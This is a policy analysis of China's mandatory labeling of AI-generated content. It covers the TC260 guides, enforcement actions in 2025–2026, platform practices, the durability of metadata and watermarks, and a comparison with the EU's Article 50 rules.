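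Sources also differ on TC260's part in the standard. According to the foreword and SESEC (2025), the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission proposed the standard and is responsible for it. The office is a Communist Party body whose staff and leadership largely overlap with CAC's. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credits TC260 and the State Administration for Market Regulation with finalizing the text, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted standard on labeling method* records TC260 as adopting it. TC260 probably did much of the technical work under the commission's authority, but the foreword doesn't confirm this because it lists no drafters.

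The documented links run through TC260's safety requirements, which cited the guide in the draft of October 2023 and again in the reference list of April 2025. The case that GB 45438-2025 drew directly on the guide rests on similarities between the two texts. Shared features such as corner notices and constant messages on a chat screen are weak evidence, because any drafter might choose them. The metadata entry is stronger evidence, because both texts specify a structured entry under the keyword "AIGC" that contains the provider's identity and a content number, and the earlier regulations prescribed no such format. GB 45438-2025 very probably took its entry from the guide, or from a source common to both, and expanded it for the platforms that now had to read it.

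## How labeling has worked since September 2025

### The practice guides of August 2025

Four days before the 2025 Labeling Measures took effect, TC260 issued six new practice guides. According to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025), they aim to help providers and platforms label and detect AI-generated material. Four explain how to write the compulsory metadata entry into text, image, audio and video files. The fifth covers protecting that entry from tampering, and the sixth covers detecting AI content. TC260 gave companies twelve days to comment on the drafts, compared with three for the 2023 guide. Like the 2023 guide, the new guides are only advice, but they explain how to comply with a standard that is now mandatory.

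Covington's summary of the 2023 guide gives the text of the metadata entry but not its position in the file. Image formats store metadata in different places, so a provider could follow the guide and still write an entry that a platform's software would miss. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, the new image guide specifies a position for the entry in each of six formats, including JPEG, PNG and GIF, and includes sample code. It also permits some alternative positions, so a platform may still have to look in more than one place.

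The draft guide for text covered PDF and Microsoft Office files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text*. A chatbot's answer saved as a PDF can therefore contain the hidden label in a standard form, but a passage copied from the chat window still has none.

The security guide addresses forgery, which the three metadata fields of 2023 could not prevent. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* describes two mechanisms, a digital signature and a binding that ties the metadata entry to one file. To create the binding, the provider calculates a hash or a "fingerprint" from the content and stores it with the entry.

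If a forger copies the signed entry from the cat picture into a genuine news photograph, the hash that the platform recalculates from the photograph won't match, which shows that the entry belongs to another file. An ordinary hash also changes completely when a single pixel changes, so a compressed copy of the cat picture could fail the same check. A fingerprint based on the picture's main features can tolerate small changes. Neither method stops anyone from deleting the entry, and GB 45438-2025 leaves security data optional, so a platform can't conclude anything from a missing signature.

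The 2023 guide contained nothing on detection. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* describes a draft of the new detection guide, which covers the design, development and testing of detectors for text, images, audio and video. OCPL calls the guidance "notably vague" and finds no standard in force for how accurately platforms must detect AI content. Providers, by contrast, have a numerical standard for the size of the lettering in their labels. None of the six guides is devoted to watermarks.

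### What the enforcement figures count

The first major enforcement action that regulators disclosed came in February 2026, five months after the rules took effect. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that CAC ordered platforms including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content for failing to label AI-generated material. A headline in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) describes the target more narrowly, as false information without an AI label, so harmless unlabeled content was probably not a priority.

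The February total equals roughly a tenth of China's average daily output of AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts that year's output at more than 2 billion clips, or about 5.5 million a day. The comparison is rough because many clips never reach a public platform and the February total may include text and pictures.

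The clearest case against a provider came on 28 April 2026, when CAC announced action over three ByteDance products. They were the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the faults, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. CAC gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters. CAC's statement cited the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI rules as well as the Labeling Measures. The news reports don't specify which labels failed, so it is unclear whether the minimum letter height was a factor.

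Other totals from 2026 are larger or better known, but they count much more than missing AI labels:

- By the end of March, platforms had removed nearly 29,000 videos in a campaign by the broadcasting regulator, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). The campaign targeted unauthorized AI alterations of classic dramas and of historical or heroic subjects, whether labeled or not.
- In early May, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, attributed 98,000 account removals to missing labels. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) probably describes the same action, and its list of faults also includes uncited sources and undisclosed fiction. The number for AI labels alone is therefore likely to be lower.
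- From May to early July, platforms removed 241,000 short videos, penalized 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. "AI-generated" is only one of six labels for short videos, and the published cases are staged dramas, such as a fictional single father delivering food with his child.
- CAC's campaign against AI misuse, which began in April, led to the removal of more than 6 million items in its first stage. The second stage had removed another 5.61 million by 2 September and penalized 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It covers false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

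Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven groups of cases from the campaign's second stage, and none concerns a missing label alone. The short-video figures suggest a milder approach to labeling faults, since platforms corrected about five labels for every video they removed.

The police mainly pursue individuals who spread falsehoods. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes ten cases that the Ministry of Public Security published in November 2026. In one, a user made a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie, a tourist area in Hunan, and now faces criminal proceedings. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) covers an earlier set of cases, including one in which a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting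 car was AI-generated.

These announcements count what officials and platforms did, not what share of AI content has a correct label, so a higher total could mean more violations, more inspections or a broader definition. OCPL adds that it is unclear how CAC and the police coordinate or refer cases to each other.

### Providers, platforms and users

The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) studied the system about ten months after the rules took effect and found that ByteDance alone took three approaches to visible labels. Dramart, its service for AI short dramas, lets users choose output without a visible label and explains their legal duties to them. Dreamina puts visible labels on free users' pictures but not on paying subscribers'. Seedance 2.0, a service for customers abroad, omits the visible label by default, though people in China can reach it through a VPN.

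The Labeling Measures don't forbid charging for output without a visible label, but the exception that allows such output was meant for practical needs, and Dreamina uses it to sell subscriptions. The notice in the 2023 guide was meant to inform viewers, and Dreamina's customers can pay to avoid it. Dreamina was one of the three products in the April case, though the news reports don't connect the penalties with its paid option.

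In February 2026 the social network RedNote said it would label AI posts itself when creators failed to do so, and would restrict the distribution of unmarked ones, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). From January to April it handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. OCPL attributes this effort to RedNote's business, which depends on contact between real people, and suggests that platforms whose revenue depends on traffic may tolerate more synthetic content.

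In February, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk noticed that many AI videos had no label, even on RedNote. OCPL found the same on RedNote and WeChat's video channels in early June. OCPL gives no sample sizes, so these observations show that unlabeled videos still circulated but not how common they were.

Platforms also label human work as AI. RedNote and Weibo users complain that detectors flag posts they wrote themselves in popular styles, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. The volume of posts makes such mistakes hard to avoid. RedNote receives over 9 million posts a day. If people write most of them, a detector that misjudges 1% of human posts would wrongly flag tens of thousands daily.

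In CCTV News' *明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”* (2025), broadcast the day before the rules took effect, legal scholar Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University argued that platforms should treat "suspected" AI content more gently than content with a confirmed metadata entry. Zhang wanted easier ways for users to object and no severe punishment in suspected cases. Other proposals in the program included a formal appeal and the publication of misjudged samples. RedNote's announced policy of restricting posts based on a detector's result fits poorly with this advice unless creators can quickly get a wrong decision reversed.

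Users must declare AI content, but some have reasons to hide it. A person spreading a fake wants viewers to believe it, while an artist may fear that an AI label will make the work seem unoriginal. OCPL found public tools and paid services for removing labels, although removing labels and supplying such tools are both banned. Flagging human-made work as AI-generated probably enlarges this market, because it gives the people who made the work a reason to evade detection.

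### Metadata and watermarks in tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that ordinary handling often destroys metadata, which is now the only compulsory hidden label. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) saved an AI-generated video on a laptop and then uploaded it to a different platform, which stripped the metadata many services rely on. The test was a journalist's check of major platforms internationally and did not measure a failure rate for Chinese ones.

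Platforms themselves cause some of the losses. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, reports that many social media sites strip metadata to save space or protect privacy. In C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata that the study examines, entries often exceed 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the content itself. China's seven fields can fit into a few hundred characters, so size is a weaker reason to discard them. Chinese platforms are legally required to read and update these fields, but they can't do so if the metadata is lost before the file reaches them.

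Signed metadata has another limit, which also applies to TC260's security guide. Fritz points out that a signer can sign false information. A platform that verifies the signature learns who made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but must still decide whether to trust the signer.

Watermarks can also fail under strong compression or deliberate attack, according to OCPL, so it is useful to test how much of the embedded message survives each kind of change. *UniMark* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory that includes such a test. The software embeds a watermark, distorts the content, tries to read the message and compares the result with the original. The image test uses 25 kinds of distortion, including JPEG compression and blurring. The audio test includes noise and MP3 compression.

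One of the toolkit's measures is bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the software reads correctly. A high score can be less useful than it sounds. If the software reads each bit of a 240-bit name correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole name without help from error correction is

0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

*UniMark* describes the kind of durability test that the 2023 guide lacked, but it reports no scores, so it doesn't show how well a watermark that followed the guide's rules would have lasted. The toolkit could add visible labels and watermarks, but Li, He and colleagues list metadata labels as future work.

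When no label or declaration is left, a platform can only look for traces of AI in the content itself. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs that AI had partly altered. Guessing would score 50% if half of the test images were genuine and the score is the share of correct answers. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from generators that were not covered in their training. A watermark could help most in these cases if the platform had the right tool to read it.

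Fritz finds that no single technique works in every context and discusses combining several. The 2023 guide, which called for both metadata and watermarks, was closer to that position than the binding standard is.

### The case for the system and the EU's alternative

OCPL considers the Chinese system more extensive on paper than the EU's rules or the voluntary C2PA commitments of US companies, because it is compulsory, has measurable requirements and assigns duties to everyone from model developers to users. An inspector can therefore measure a label's letters against the 5% minimum, and a provider can't excuse a missing label by saying that the platform should have added it.

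Zhang also mentions that AI companies can use hidden labels to filter machine-made material out of their training data. Technical details that providers submit in their filings can help officials trace illegal content to a service or user. Both benefits depend on the label surviving. Li (2025), of the state research institute CAICT, argues that the rollout has to be gradual, with different steps for different technologies, companies and uses. On that view, gaps in the first year are part of the plan. The argument would be easier to assess if regulators published a target for detection or for the share of content with labels.

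In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. Fritz explains that the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Unlike GB 45438-2025, the article doesn't prescribe a metadata format or a letter size. It also doesn't itself require a set number of marking layers, but a provider that used only easily lost metadata might struggle to show that its marking was robust.

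The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to explain how companies can comply, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's AI labeling rules arrive with a voluntary code* (2026). The code is voluntary, like TC260's practice guides. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), also from June, the Article 50 duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, explains that signatories that use AI in their work agree to disclose marked content with a common set of icons. The code covers error rates and robustness to editing, but OCPL finds no numerical thresholds in it.

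The EU requires organizations and professionals who use AI to disclose deepfakes, but the Act doesn't cover people who use AI privately. China requires anyone who posts AI content to declare it, and requires platforms to check. This gives Chinese regulators more chances to catch missing labels, but it also produces the mistaken flags that artists and writers complain about.

China's chain of labeling duties has a gap for content made with foreign tools. If someone in China makes a picture with a foreign tool and posts it on a Chinese platform, the file may never have had an AIGC entry. The platform then depends on the user to declare that the picture is AI-generated, or on its own detector.
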